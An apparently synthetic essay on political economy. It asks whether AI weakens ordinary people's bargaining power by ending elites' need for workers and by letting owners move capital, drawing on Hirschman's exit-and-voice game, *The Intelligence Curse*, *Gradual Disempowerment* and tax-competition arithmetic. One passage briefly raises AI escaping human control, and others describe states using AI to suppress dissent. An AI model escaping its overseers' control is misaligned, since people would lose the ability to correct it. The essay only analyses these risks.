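# Exit options for elites and the incentive to share the gains from AI

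## How leaving and being needed decide who gets heard

Bargaining over the gains from artificial intelligence (AI) is the contest over who receives the income that AI systems produce and who has power over decisions about them. We can infer little about who holds that power from how the income is divided. A government may pay every household a cheque and hold no elections, and a country with free elections may let nearly all the new income go to a few thousand shareholders.

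Governments and owners of wealth have shared some of their power and wealth, partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and partly because they could not easily leave. AI may weaken both reasons. Some writers expect owners who no longer need workers to stop sharing, and some expect owners who can move to effectively set their own taxes. Others reply that the possibility of leaving restrains governments, or that voters and states will keep enough power to claim a share whatever the owners prefer. Each position rests on a view of how much influence people gain from being able to leave and from being needed.

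### Rulers, owners and everyone else

The bargaining is between rulers, owners and everyone else. Rulers are the people who run a state, elected or not. Owners are the people and firms that own or control AI systems, the chips and data centres behind them, and the wealth that comes from them. Most people in the third group live mainly on what they earn from work. "Elites" refers to both rulers and owners where the difference between them does not matter.

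Rulers, owners and everybody else have each needed things from the other two, and in Europe those needs grew up around war. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared early rulers with racketeers, who charge for protection against dangers partly of their own making. Kings needed money to beat their rivals, so they taxed the people under their control and cultivated merchants and lenders who could supply credit. Tilly takes an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane. A prince who spends 50 on armed force and collects 75 in taxes keeps 25. A merchant who pays 10 towards that bill, while foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 for the same access to markets, comes out 5 ahead of them, so both prince and merchant gain. Tilly claims that popular resistance forced rulers to concede protection to everybody else and accept limits on their own conduct.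 He admits that the essay has few illustrations and almost no evidence, so it is more useful for describing who needed whom than for proving why they acted as they did.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that modern states have needed labour, taxes and military service from their citizens, and credits that need with much of the growth of public schooling and political rights. States depend on people's cooperation as well as their votes. Tax collection works mostly because people comply without direct enforcement, and even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with people, who may refuse orders. The paper argues that AI could reduce each of these forms of dependence, and it cites rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil rents, as places that already depend less on their citizens.

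Owners have needed workers to run their businesses, customers to buy from them, and rulers to enforce contracts and guard property. Rulers have wanted owners to keep investing, because investment brings jobs and revenue. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's argument that as long as AI complements people, they "remain indispensable for value creation" and keep their bargaining power in labour markets and in politics.

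### Exit, voice and dependence

The vocabulary of exit and voice comes largely from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* asked what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state lets them down. They can leave (exit) or try to change things (voice). Parents unhappy with a school, for example, may move their child or complain at a meeting. *Exit and Voice*, in the magazine First Things, quotes a passage in which voice runs "all the way from faint grumbling to violent protest". Voting, lobbying and campaign money are also forms of voice.

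Exit means withdrawing oneself, one's money or one's cooperation instead of arguing, so a strike and a company's move abroad are both exits. An exit threat is the prospect of such a withdrawal, and it is credible only if the party making it would do better by leaving than by staying on the terms offered.

Whether people get heard also depends on the other side's dependence on them, meaning how much it would lose if they withdrew. Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) gives a definition of dependence that sociologists still find useful. A depends on B more the more A wants something B provides, and less the more easily A can get it elsewhere. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. A home builder who needs a loan depends heavily on the only lender in town, but only a little on any one lender among twenty. So a claim that someone has power is incomplete unless it specifies over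 whom. People can also lose power without changing themselves. If an employer can buy the same work from a software company, its employees lose some of their power over it, even though their skills are the same.

Emerson also listed four ways the weaker side can restore the balance. It can want less of what the stronger side offers, find another source, make itself more valued, or form a coalition that cuts off the stronger side's alternatives. A union that signs up a whole trade does the last of these, and a law that stopped employers from replacing staff with software would also cut off their alternatives.

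### The game, step by step

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned Hirschman's ideas into a game between a government and a citizen, who can represent a whole group. Before the game starts, the government has taken something from the citizen. It may have raised a tax, cut a service or removed a civil right, so the game applies equally well to disputes over income and over power. In the game, what the government took is worth 1.

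The group moves first. It can exit and receive E, the value of its next-best option. It can stay loyal, which here means only that it accepts the loss and carries on as before, with a payoff of 0. Or it can use voice, which lowers its payoff by c, an amount always above zero. The government then either gives the benefit back or ignores the complaint. If the government ignores it, the group chooses between leaving and staying. The government values the group's loyalty at L, which may represent political support, continued work or continued investment.

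| What happens | The group gets | The government gets |
|---|---|---|
| The group exits at once | E | 1 |
| The group stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| The group uses voice and the government gives way | 1 − c | L |
| The group uses voice, the government ignores it, the group exits | E − c | 1 |
| The group uses voice, the government ignores it, the group stays | −c | 1 + L |

Backward induction solves such a game by working from the last move back to the first. At the last move, the group has complained and got nowhere. It has lost c whether it leaves or stays, so it leaves only if E is above 0.

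If E is 0 or less, the government knows that the group will stay even if ignored. It gets 1 + L by ignoring the complaint and only L by giving way, so it ignores the complaint, however much it values the group. If E is above 0, the group will leave if ignored. The government then gets 1 by ignoring the complaint and L by giving way, so it gives way only if L is above 1.

A group that expects the government to yield speaks up if 1 − c is greater than E, and otherwise leaves. A group that expects to be ignored does not speak up. It leaves if E is above 0 and otherwise accepts the loss. Voice therefore works only when E is above 0 and L is above 1. In the game, a government that does not need the group lets it leave, so a good outside option is not power in itself, though many writers had treated it that way.

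As an invented example, take workers with E = 0.4 (perhaps what they could live on during a strike), c = 0.2 and L = 3. If the government ignored their protest, they would withdraw their labour, because that would leave them with 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 rather than −0.2. The government would then get 1, but it gets 3 by giving way, so it gives way and the workers end up with 0.8. Now suppose AI can do most of their work, so L falls to 0.5, while their skill at protest is unchanged and c stays at 0.2. Giving way would bring the government 0.5, and ignoring them would bring it 1. The workers foresee that they would be ignored, so they leave without protesting and get 0.4.

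| Group | E | c | L | Government's payoff if it gives way | Government's payoff if it ignores them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before AI | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | It gives way; they end with 0.8 |
| Workers after AI | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | It would ignore them; they leave with 0.4 |
| Owners of AI capital | 0.7 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 1 | It gives way; they end with 0.8 |

The owners in the last row are strong because they can put their money elsewhere and the government badly wants it to stay, which is also why mobile wealth can hold down tax rates. Clark and colleagues stress the first reason: even a government that depended equally on capital and labour would listen more to capital, because capital can leave more easily. AI could also weaken workers' exit options. If software does a job everywhere, the next-best employer pays less too, and once E drops to 0 the workers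 do not even leave.

The game sets the sum in dispute at 1 and measures the value of a group's loyalty, L, relative to it. If workers' loyalty is worth 3 billion to a government and the sum in dispute is 1 billion, L is 3. If the disputed sum rises to 6 billion while the workers stay just as productive, L falls to 0.5. Larger gains from AI could therefore silence a group before anyone lost a job.

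Real bargaining is less all-or-nothing than this, because governments can return part of the benefit. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* uses the usual rule for splitting a gain, from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal that maximises the product of what each side gains over having no deal. If the government returns a part s of the benefit, the group gains s − E over leaving, and the government gains L − s over letting it leave. The product is largest when s is midway between E and L. Workers with L = 3 get everything back, because the midpoint, 1.7, is more than the whole benefit. The amount returned now falls gradually as L falls, instead of dropping suddenly, but workers with L = 0.5 still get only 0.45, which is 0.05 more than they would get by leaving.

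How far L would fall depends on what it includes. Clark and colleagues count a vote against the incumbent as exit because it withdraws support, although most people would call it voice. On their reading, L includes votes as well as output and taxes, and AI does not vote. If elections still decide who governs, a large bloc of voters who could switch to another party may keep L above 1 long after their work has stopped mattering.

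### Threats that work leave no trace

In the basic game, a government that will have to hand the benefit back has no reason to take it, so Clark and colleagues add an opening move in which the government decides whether to take anything. A government that needs the group and knows the group could leave takes nothing. This gives it the whole of L, whereas if it took the benefit, faced a protest and gave way, it would end with L minus the cost of the protest. The owners in the example therefore keep the full 1 without any visible action and without losing 0.2 by complaining.

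Emerson defined power in 1962 as a potential that need not show itself in every encounter. The Wallenbergs, a Swedish family whose motto translates as "To be, not to be seen", are an illustration. According to press reports, they controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s.

Counting departures is a poor way to measure exit threats, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. A count of the rich people who moved after a tax rise, or of the data centres that went elsewhere, includes only cases in which the threat failed to stop the tax. It misses the taxes that no minister dared to propose. The amount of lobbying is a misleading measure of influence for a similar reason, since the best-placed actors have the least need to lobby. But if both departures and their absence are taken as evidence that exit matters, nothing could count against the claim.

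Silence can also mislead observers about how much a government needs its citizens. For decades most East Germans put up with their government, and observers thought the regime was stable and could manage without its citizens' goodwill. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and East Germans could get out for the first time since the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Protests filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin, and the party eventually opened the Wall. The party had needed its citizens all along (L was high in the game), but it had been able to ignore them safely because they could not leave (E was below 0).

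Uncertainty also affects who gets heard. If a government cannot tell whether a group is able to leave, a group with no exit option can bluff, and Clark and colleagues find that the bluff can work. Such groups benefit from not revealing that they can't leave. A group's uncertainty about whether the government needs it is less helpful to the government. A group that doubts it is needed may leave when a complaint would have succeeded, and a group that wrongly believes it is needed will protest and get nothing.

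The best way round the problem is to look for outside events that suddenly change E or L, as the Hungarian border did. In Sweden, severe frosts in the 1860s pushed people to emigrate to the United States, and more of them left from places close to a port of emigration. *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz 2019) uses this pattern to estimate that emigration raised labour movement membership, strike participation, voting and, in time, welfare spending in the places people left. Uppsala University's *Emigration also affects those who stay behind* suggests that this happened because the chance of a job in America improved workers' position against Swedish employers, so more of them took the risk of organising. That is an effect of E, but emigration also made the remaining workers scarcer, which would raise L, and this evidence cannot be used to separate the two effects. Pettersson-Lidbom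 (2022) has published a comment on the study, so its results are better treated as suggestive than settled.

War changes L more directly, because a state that needs a mass army needs nearly everyone. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage compared countries that fought in the First World War with countries that stayed out, and found that over the past century mass mobilisation went with notably steeper taxes on the rich. Without war, neither universal suffrage nor left-wing government reliably brought a large increase. They attribute the rise to a belief that if the poor gave their sons, it was fair for the rich to give their money. A bargain struck under threat is a different explanation, but the two would be hard to tell apart in tax records.

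Rulers' need for ordinary people as soldiers has risen and fallen with technology before. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, while precise long-range weapons made them less desirable in the late twentieth.

### People with no way out

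Schoppa (2022), in *Taking Voice Seriously*, disputes the claim that people who cannot leave have no voice. Schoppa grants that this conclusion follows from the assumptions of Clark and colleagues, but objects to the assumptions. Their game starts with a group that has already organised itself, whereas Schoppa argues that getting organised is most of politics and that people are most likely to manage it when they cannot leave.

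Organising is hard because each person would rather let others do the work and share the result. People get past this when they expect enough others to join. Schoppa takes two triggers for that expectation from the political scientist Luis Medina. One is a shock that worsens many people's lives at once. Medina's example is a dictator considering whether to multiply the price of water by five. Nobody can stop drinking water or find a cheaper supply nearby, so the increase would affect everyone together, and each person could guess how the neighbours feel. The other trigger is a dense network of personal ties, which forms where people stay for years and thins out where they come and go.

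Clark and colleagues mostly assume that both sides know everything and that one side's gain is the other's loss. Schoppa drops both assumptions, which gives governments more reason to listen. A dictator who does not know how much people will bear can double the price of water, then triple it, and watch for the first signs of trouble. Early protest gives the dictator that information, and it can change policy long before it could topple anyone. Rulers also want people to have something left to tax next year. Schoppa cites research by Ahmed and Stasavage on agricultural societies, where rulers were more likely to set up councils if uneven soil made it hard to judge what peasants could afford to pay. These rulers were willing to bear the cost of making it easier for people to speak up because they needed the information.

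Together, the two arguments give a U-shaped curve, with governments responding most when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible, and least in between. In that middle range, the most energetic people leave one by one, and the rest stay and keep quiet. Schoppa's example is school vouchers, which may give parents enough choice to stop them organising but too little to make schools compete. The curve comes from theory, and Schoppa calls for experiments to test it.

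If this argument is right, the pace of automation affects politics as well as incomes. If AI takes over one occupation at a time while others go on hiring, the most employable people in each trade will retrain and leave, and those who remain will be fewer and less organised. A sudden loss of work across most occupations would be far worse for workers, but, as with the price of water, even the most employable would find it hard to escape the problem by leaving.

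Schoppa's reply shows how people with a poor E might still make themselves heard, but it assumes throughout that the government has something to lose by not listening. A dictator fears an uprising, and an elected government fears the next election. Schoppa concedes that where interests are wholly opposed and everyone is fully informed, even an organised group must be able to withhold something the ruler needs. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state with advanced AI might foresee unrest and shut it down early, and might need few people to do so. People who could not leave such a state might organise well and still go unheard, because L, the state's need for them, would be too low.

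## The view that owners who do not need workers will stop sharing

On this view, governments and firms shared mainly because they needed people (a high L in the game), and AI is about to end that need. Drago and Laine give the fullest version in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The title adapts the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have poorer citizens than countries with more varied economies. They expect income from AI to affect states and companies in the same way, because it too depends little on the population's work.

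### Income that does not need workers

Drago and Laine start from the premise that "powerful actors don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart." By powerful actors they mean states, companies and large bureaucracies. They think these actors look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting.

Governments and companies share partly as an investment. A government that builds a school collects more tax later, when the pupils earn more. Roads and honest courts also pay back over time. Silicon Valley companies have given programmers free meals and laundry, which add little to revenue but may stop a rival from hiring the programmers away. People this valuable to employers and governments can also ask for things that bring no financial return, and sometimes they get them.

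Earlier office technology did not remove the need for workers. Firms bought laptops for their junior analysts because a laptop could not do an analyst's job. Drago and Laine imagine a system released in 2030 that works 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better than junior staff and costs $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than they do. A manager who liked the staff might keep them until a competitor let its own staff go. Once such systems do most of the work, companies earn their money from AI and states earn theirs by taxing those companies. Neither gets a return on educating, employing or insuring everyone else, so Drago and Laine expect both to stop doing so.

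Proponents of this view apply it even to jobs that people will always want a human to do. Most parents would prefer a human teacher to software. But a government that expects no future tax from the pupils has lost its economic reason to fund the school, and parents without wages cannot pay the fees.

Owners would not need ordinary customers either. Companies could trade with each other and with states, and rich individuals could pay for projects such as settling Mars. A café chain would lose its customers, while landlords and energy companies would earn more than ever.

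Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If other governments came to rely that heavily on AI companies, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse had begun.

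Drago and Laine expect the problem to be worse with AI than with oil. Oil may run out or lose its market, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to prepare its people for other work. An oil state also needs people to run its wells, offices and army. Drago and Laine expect AI to keep improving and eventually do those jobs too.

### What the argument assumes about AI

The argument concerns "labour-replacing AI", which Drago and Laine define as AI that does the vast majority of today's paid tasks so well and so cheaply that human work on them has almost no market value. They expect large firms to replace workers in stages, first by hiring fewer beginners and later by dismissing managers. Regulation, unions, sceptical investors and the difficulty of automating long projects could slow this. Manual work would last until robots improved.

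Much of the argument depends on the words "vast majority". Drago and Laine cite modelling by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse as machines take over the last tasks. In another scenario from the model, the last few tasks are not automated, and wages fall sharply and then recover. Drago and Laine also quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. People could lose a good deal of bargaining power before wages fell below subsistence, but these estimates allow for a long period in which human work still matters.

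Drago and Laine doubt that governments would make up for lost wages with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Public budgets are already tight, and Drago and Laine expect the growth needed to pay for it to arrive only with general-purpose robots, after many office workers have lost their jobs. They also cite *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes every large reduction in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemic. Scheve and Stasavage's tax records are consistent with the claim about war.

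*The Intelligence Curse* also assumes that several companies and states will have powerful AI, and that the systems will do what their owners ask. In a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one reader objected that AI able to run the whole economy would already be able to make weapons and might escape human control, which would make unemployment a minor worry. The authors agreed that this was a danger, but replied that people who survived it would still have lost their jobs and their leverage.

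### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Some states with large resource incomes treat their citizens well. Norway invests its oil money in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine attribute this to the democracy and capable civil service Norway had before it found oil. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who finds it hard to say how far other countries could copy Norway's approach.

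Oman is a harder case for them, because it had no democracy to protect its people. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare it with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by how threatened the rulers felt. Oman's ruler faced a credible threat of revolt and provided public services to win support.

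Drago and Laine do not think this is an escape from the curse, because the ruler still has no economic reason to look after people and can return to repression when the danger passes. AI would also help rulers detect a revolt early, and cheap armed drones could help them defeat it.

The sultan of Oman did not need his subjects' taxes but paid for their health care anyway, so a loss of economic value is not enough to end sharing. The argument also has to show that people would lose the power to frighten or remove their rulers.

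The same LessWrong reader objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, both examples in the essays, differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what good institutions do. *The Intelligence Curse* replied with research on where states get their money. Karl argues that countries living on the same export develop similar states unless they built a strong state first, as Norway did. Centeno describes the state in nineteenth-century Peru, which lived on guano (bird droppings sold as fertiliser), abolished other taxes and had almost no contact with its own society. These histories show that easy income lets a state ignore its people. Theories of oil states disagree on whether rulers with such income share less on average, which is a separate, statistical question.

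### States that drift without a plan

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence over rulers without anyone intending it. Governments would adopt AI for ordinary reasons, such as matching a rival country's army or processing claims faster than clerks can. Rulers may also prefer AI officials because they don't take bribes or build a following of their own. Each change may be sensible in itself, but it reduces the number of people whose cooperation the government needs.

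Citizens would lose leverage in production, surveillance and military force. If a general strike cut national output by 2 per cent instead of 40 per cent, a government could wait for it to end.

Surveillance used to require many informants and analysts, and how much they could read and hear limited how many people a state could watch. Software removes much of that limit. At least 75 of 176 countries were using AI surveillance in 2019, according to the Carnegie Endowment's index.

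Replacing soldiers and police with autonomous weapons is the most speculative of these changes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government's soldiers and police come from its own population, so it risks losing their loyalty if it hurts that population too badly. Autonomous weapons have no ties to the population, but they need supplies, repairs and software, and the people who provide these could refuse.

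Elections could continue and politicians would still pass laws, but they might rely on AI to tell them what to pass, how to draft it and what existing law means. Citizens might get safer streets and faster services while finding government decisions harder to understand or challenge. A government that wanted to cut citizens' rights would lose less by doing so.

These steps are plausible, but no country has yet gone through all of them together. Oil states are the closest comparison, and they still have human police. Kulveit and colleagues think laws could slow the process, such as those requiring human oversight of important decisions. They doubt such limits would last, because companies would gain more by evading a rule the more money it cost them, and countries that kept the rule might fall behind those that did not.

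### Why rulers gave people the vote

*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) starts by reviewing research on why elites gave up power when democracies first formed, and finds three main reasons. First, economic growth narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so the rich had less to fear from voters who might tax them. Second, rulers who needed mass armies and war taxes offered the vote in return, and most European countries passed universal suffrage laws around major wars. Third, industry needed educated workers, and those workers could bargain.

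Fear of revolution is another popular explanation for democratization. Britain's prime minister Earl Grey reportedly defended electoral reform as a way "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel doubts that this fear was the main cause, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per hundred people in 2007 and still needed NATO's air power to remove Muammar al-Qaddafi. If von Knebel is right, elites no longer needing workers and soldiers threatens the vote more than better surveillance of potential rebels does.

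Von Knebel treats the survival of democracy as a separate question. Democracies have tended to grow faster than autocracies, and Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 per cent. Democracies have also won more of their wars, perhaps because their leaders choose wars more carefully. And they have handled information better than centralised states such as the Soviet Union, whose planners could not process enough of it. Von Knebel thinks this last advantage is the one AI is most likely to erase, since an autocrat could use AI to analyse a whole country's data in one place.

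Other effects are less clear. Studies disagree on whether democracies innovate more. Skilled engineers are still scarce, but a country can compete for them without educating everyone to that level. Autonomous weapons might spread widely enough to make rebels more dangerous, which would give rulers a new reason to offer people the vote.

Von Knebel admits that democracy is too recent to provide much data. Also, even if we know why rulers extended the vote, we cannot infer from that when they would take it back. Britain, France and the United States kept universal suffrage after they ended conscription, but they still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers. Their experience therefore does not show what would happen if those needs disappeared too.

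### Skills, transfers and political say

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish between lower investment in people's skills, lower income transfers to them, and a loss of political say. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI, does this. It moves from how citizens could lose control of the state to the claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fall in child deaths in Oman. A state can provide good hospitals to citizens who have no way to remove its ruler.

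The argument best supports the claim about skills. Suppose a government spends 100 on a pupil's education and later collects an extra 150 in tax. If AI cuts the extra tax to 30, the spending no longer pays for itself, however kind or selfish the rulers are. Investment may fall even before the machines are ready. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace, which would make the replacement more likely. A government could still fund schools because parents demand them or because it values education, but it would have lost a strong financial reason to do so.

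It gives much less support to the claim about transfers. Governments pay pensions to people who will mostly never work again, so future tax revenue cannot be the reason. Pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Payments that depend on votes, fear of unrest or a sense of fairness could continue after workers are no longer needed, if those pressures remained.

Political influence is an intermediate case. Rulers who need fewer taxpayers and soldiers have less reason to tolerate opposition, and AI could make repression cheaper. But courts, parties and voters also defend voting rights, and these defenders do not automatically disappear when people lose their economic value.

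Transfers can even weaken citizens' political influence. If most households lived on government payments, they would lose the leverage they had as taxpayers, and the government would gain economic leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as moving the problem from the economy to the state. Von Knebel suggests that elites might keep providing basic services, as Gulf rulers do, and that such autocracies could be the most stable because they would also be popular. But citizens could not easily stop a later ruler from cutting the payments.

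In Drago and Laine's best case, the transfers continue. They imagine a society "like a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", in which everyone lives well but people without capital have almost no chance of changing anything beyond their own circle. They consider this a serious loss.

### If rival developers compete the profits away

The comparison with oil states depends on AI earning a rent, meaning income above what it costs to keep something in production. Rents last only where competitors cannot easily offer the same thing. Oil owners do not have to reinvent their product every year, whereas an AI developer has to keep spending because its model loses value as soon as a rival releases a better or cheaper one. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead over every other model. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had made models that surpassed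 the original version.

*Up the Stack*, an essay on the business of AI, predicts that competition will push the price of using models towards the cost of running them, because models are much alike and customers can switch easily. Developers would then make little lasting profit from the models themselves. They might make more by selling products built on top of the models, which business customers could find harder to leave.

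Some economists and antitrust scholars expect AI to become a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can serve the whole market most cheaply. Training a model is expensive but answering a question is cheap, just as a railway is expensive to build but cheap to run. More users may also bring more data, and so better models. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject this conclusion in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They observe that developers now compete more over the virtual environments in which models learn by doing than over the size of their data. They also argue that some market power may be useful, because the prospect of profit encourages invention. On that account, the owners of AI would earn some rent, but far less securely than the owners of an oil field.

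In an invented example, an employee costs 50 a year, and an AI system that does the same job costs 9 to run. A monopolist could charge 45 for the system, which would save the employer 5 and leave the monopolist 36 after running costs. Competition might cut the price to 9, saving the employer 41, and the employer would perhaps pass most of that on to customers. In both cases the employee loses 50 in wages.

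Competition therefore changes who gains from AI without restoring the need for workers. Drago and Laine expect that owners of land, energy and chips could also gain. Trammell and Ho (2026) note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that the share of income going to capital could rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs remained. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people do.) This income would come from owning useful things, whether or not the owners had a monopoly.

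The objection is stronger against the comparison with oil states. An oil ruler controls a few wells, whereas a competitive AI industry would spread its gains among many firms and consumers, none of whom could simply cut off the supply. Falling prices would help people who still had an income but do little for those without one. A government might also find it easier to tax one profitable monopolist than a dozen developers spending all they earned to compete with each other.

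### Rulers who want more than revenue

Drago and Laine first state their premise about motives too strongly, then soften it. They give three reasons why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries. Moral ideas changed after the Enlightenment, societies became rich enough to help, and states gained from having free, educated citizens. They expect AI to make help more affordable, affect moral ideas in complicated ways, and end the state's gain from having such citizens.

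So even on their account, AI removes only one of the reasons for sharing, and rulers sometimes act on the others. In 2020, for example, many governments closed large parts of their economies to protect people from Covid-19, although the disease was most dangerous to the old, who pay relatively little tax.

Helping people could also become much easier to afford. If a country with an income of 100 spends 20 on transfers, and AI raises its income to 1,000, the same payments would take only 2 per cent of its income. Rulers would not need to be very generous to keep them going.

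Owners may not share even when sharing is cheap. The United States expanded its child tax credit in 2021, which lifted about 3.7 million children out of poverty, and Congress then let the expansion lapse. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on AI companies' offers to help pay for redistribution, warns against relying on such offers because social contracts "tend to get extracted from the powerful by the affected". If so, people who no longer had labor to withhold would struggle to extract one.

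Drago and Laine's main reply is that a state that spends its AI income on its people may fall behind a competing state that spends it on more AI. They draw on *Anarchy as Architect*, by MacInnes and colleagues, which argues that technology limits which kinds of society can survive. Bronze was scarce, so it could arm only a small elite, who fought from chariots and held most of the power. Iron could arm much of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread.

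In the LessWrong discussion, they conceded that this kind of selection is often slow, though rapid progress in AI might compress it into a few years. A rich state that spent only 2 per cent of its income on sharing seems unlikely to lose to its rivals for that reason alone. Competition would do more harm if the owners who paid for the transfers could move their business to a country that required them to pay less.

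## The view that owners who can leave will set their own taxes

Voters and their government may want to share the gains from AI but be unable to, because the owners can take the money elsewhere. This view depends on E in the game, which is what a group would get by leaving, whereas the argument about unneeded workers depended on L. Even if workers stayed as useful as ever and elections stayed free, owners would still have a large say in how much tax they paid.

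### Money that can fly

*Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) traces this view to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when trade and finance created wealth that owners could move. The English theorist James Harrington compared riches to hawks, with land hooded on the perch and money "the swiftest of flight".

Montesquieu welcomed this. Merchants had begun to use bills of exchange, written orders to pay a sum in another place, so a rich trader could send wealth abroad without leaving a trace. A king who seized property at will would soon find little left to seize, so he would have to govern more wisely than he had intended.

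Adam Smith wrote that land cannot be hidden or moved, but the owner of capital is "properly a citizen of the world" and would take it out of a country that taxed too heavily or pried too closely. Because capital employs people, losing it would also dry up the country's other sources of revenue. Smith observed that states had therefore settled for rough estimates when taxing such wealth. David Hume criticized one group of mobile owners, the holders of government debt, because they could spend their income anywhere in the world and had no connection with the state.

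Hirschman accepted that capital flight sometimes restrains arbitrary rulers. But he noticed that owners also moved their money when a government planned to tax the privileges of the rich or spread the benefits of growth more evenly. The threat could stop a reform, even one by an elected government, or at least make it more costly. Hirschman concluded that the kind of exit Montesquieu had praised now "damages the capability of capitalism to reform itself".

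Hirschman expected the largest countries to suffer least from capital flight, because owners there feel they have nowhere to go. They turn instead to voice, defending capitalism in public and conceding some reforms, as in Victorian England and the twentieth-century United States. In many poorer countries owners could leave, and reform repeatedly ran into trouble. Hirschman admitted that this account did not fit an important group of small countries, which had kept their people and capital even though leaving was easy.

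### The rate that raises the most

A short formula gives the limit that mobility puts on a tax. Let t be the tax rate, and let B be the tax base, the income or wealth that the tax would fall on if the rate were zero. Owners keep 1 − t of each unit. Assume that the base shrinks in proportion to (1 − t) raised to the power e, where e measures how strongly owners react. If e is 1, a 1 per cent fall in what owners keep shrinks the base by 1 per cent. Revenue is then

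R = t × B × (1 − t)^e

A slightly higher rate collects more from the base that stays but shrinks the base. The slope of revenue R is B × (1 − t)^(e − 1) × (1 − t − et), which is positive at low rates and negative at high ones. It reaches zero when t(1 + e) = 1, so revenue is greatest at t = 1/(1 + e).

| e | Rate that raises the most | Base left, out of 100 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 58 | 38 |
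| 1 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 20% | 41 | 8 |

If a government facing e = 4 taxed at 50 per cent, it would be left with about 6 of its 100 and would collect 3. The formula gives a ceiling, and most governments would want to stay below it, because near the ceiling a further rise brings in almost no revenue but still drives away owners and whatever jobs and investment they provide.

The value of e depends on how large an area the tax covers. Someone who moves a few miles out of a city can keep the same customers, language and friends. Leaving a country is harder, so e is lower for a national tax. Nobody can move away from a worldwide tax, so its e would be the lowest, though owners could still respond by saving less, investing less or hiding more.

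Governments can also change how readily people move in response to taxes. Hirschman thought small countries held on to people by offering things that other countries lacked, such as peace, civil liberties or a fairly equal society. He thought people also stayed because of "understood complexity", meaning that they know how to get things done in their own odd country and can't take that knowledge with them. In *Taxation and Migration*, Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2020) report that people's responses to taxes vary greatly with the size of the jurisdiction, how far tax policy is coordinated, and policies other than tax. They warn against treating large responses as an argument for less redistribution.

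Suppose a hundred identical cities each face e = 4. Of this, 3.5 comes from owners moving to the other cities and 0.5 from owners saving less or hiding more. If all the cities charge the same rate, nobody gains by moving and only the 0.5 matters. They would raise the most revenue by all charging 67 per cent, which would bring each city 38.

Suppose one city cuts its rate to 60 per cent. Its owners keep 40 out of 100 instead of 33, which is 1.2 times as much. The base grows with the fourth power of the share owners keep, and 1.2 to the power of 4 is about 2, so the city's base roughly doubles from 58 to 120 and its revenue rises from 38 to 72. Every other city has the same reason to cut. The cutting stops at 20 per cent, where no city can gain by going lower on its own, and each city then collects 18. All hundred governments would prefer the original rate, but none can keep it unless the others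 do.

The example also shows that owners in this position do not quite set their own taxes. Competition stops lowering the tax rate at 20 per cent because a city that went lower would lose more revenue from its existing owners than it gained from new ones. The rate would fall close to zero only if moving cost owners almost nothing.

### Agreements that members can leave

Governments could avoid this by agreeing on a common or minimum tax rate. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a higher global minimum tax on the most profitable companies, building on an OECD plan. Such an agreement has to hold even though its members will be tempted to cheat and then to leave.

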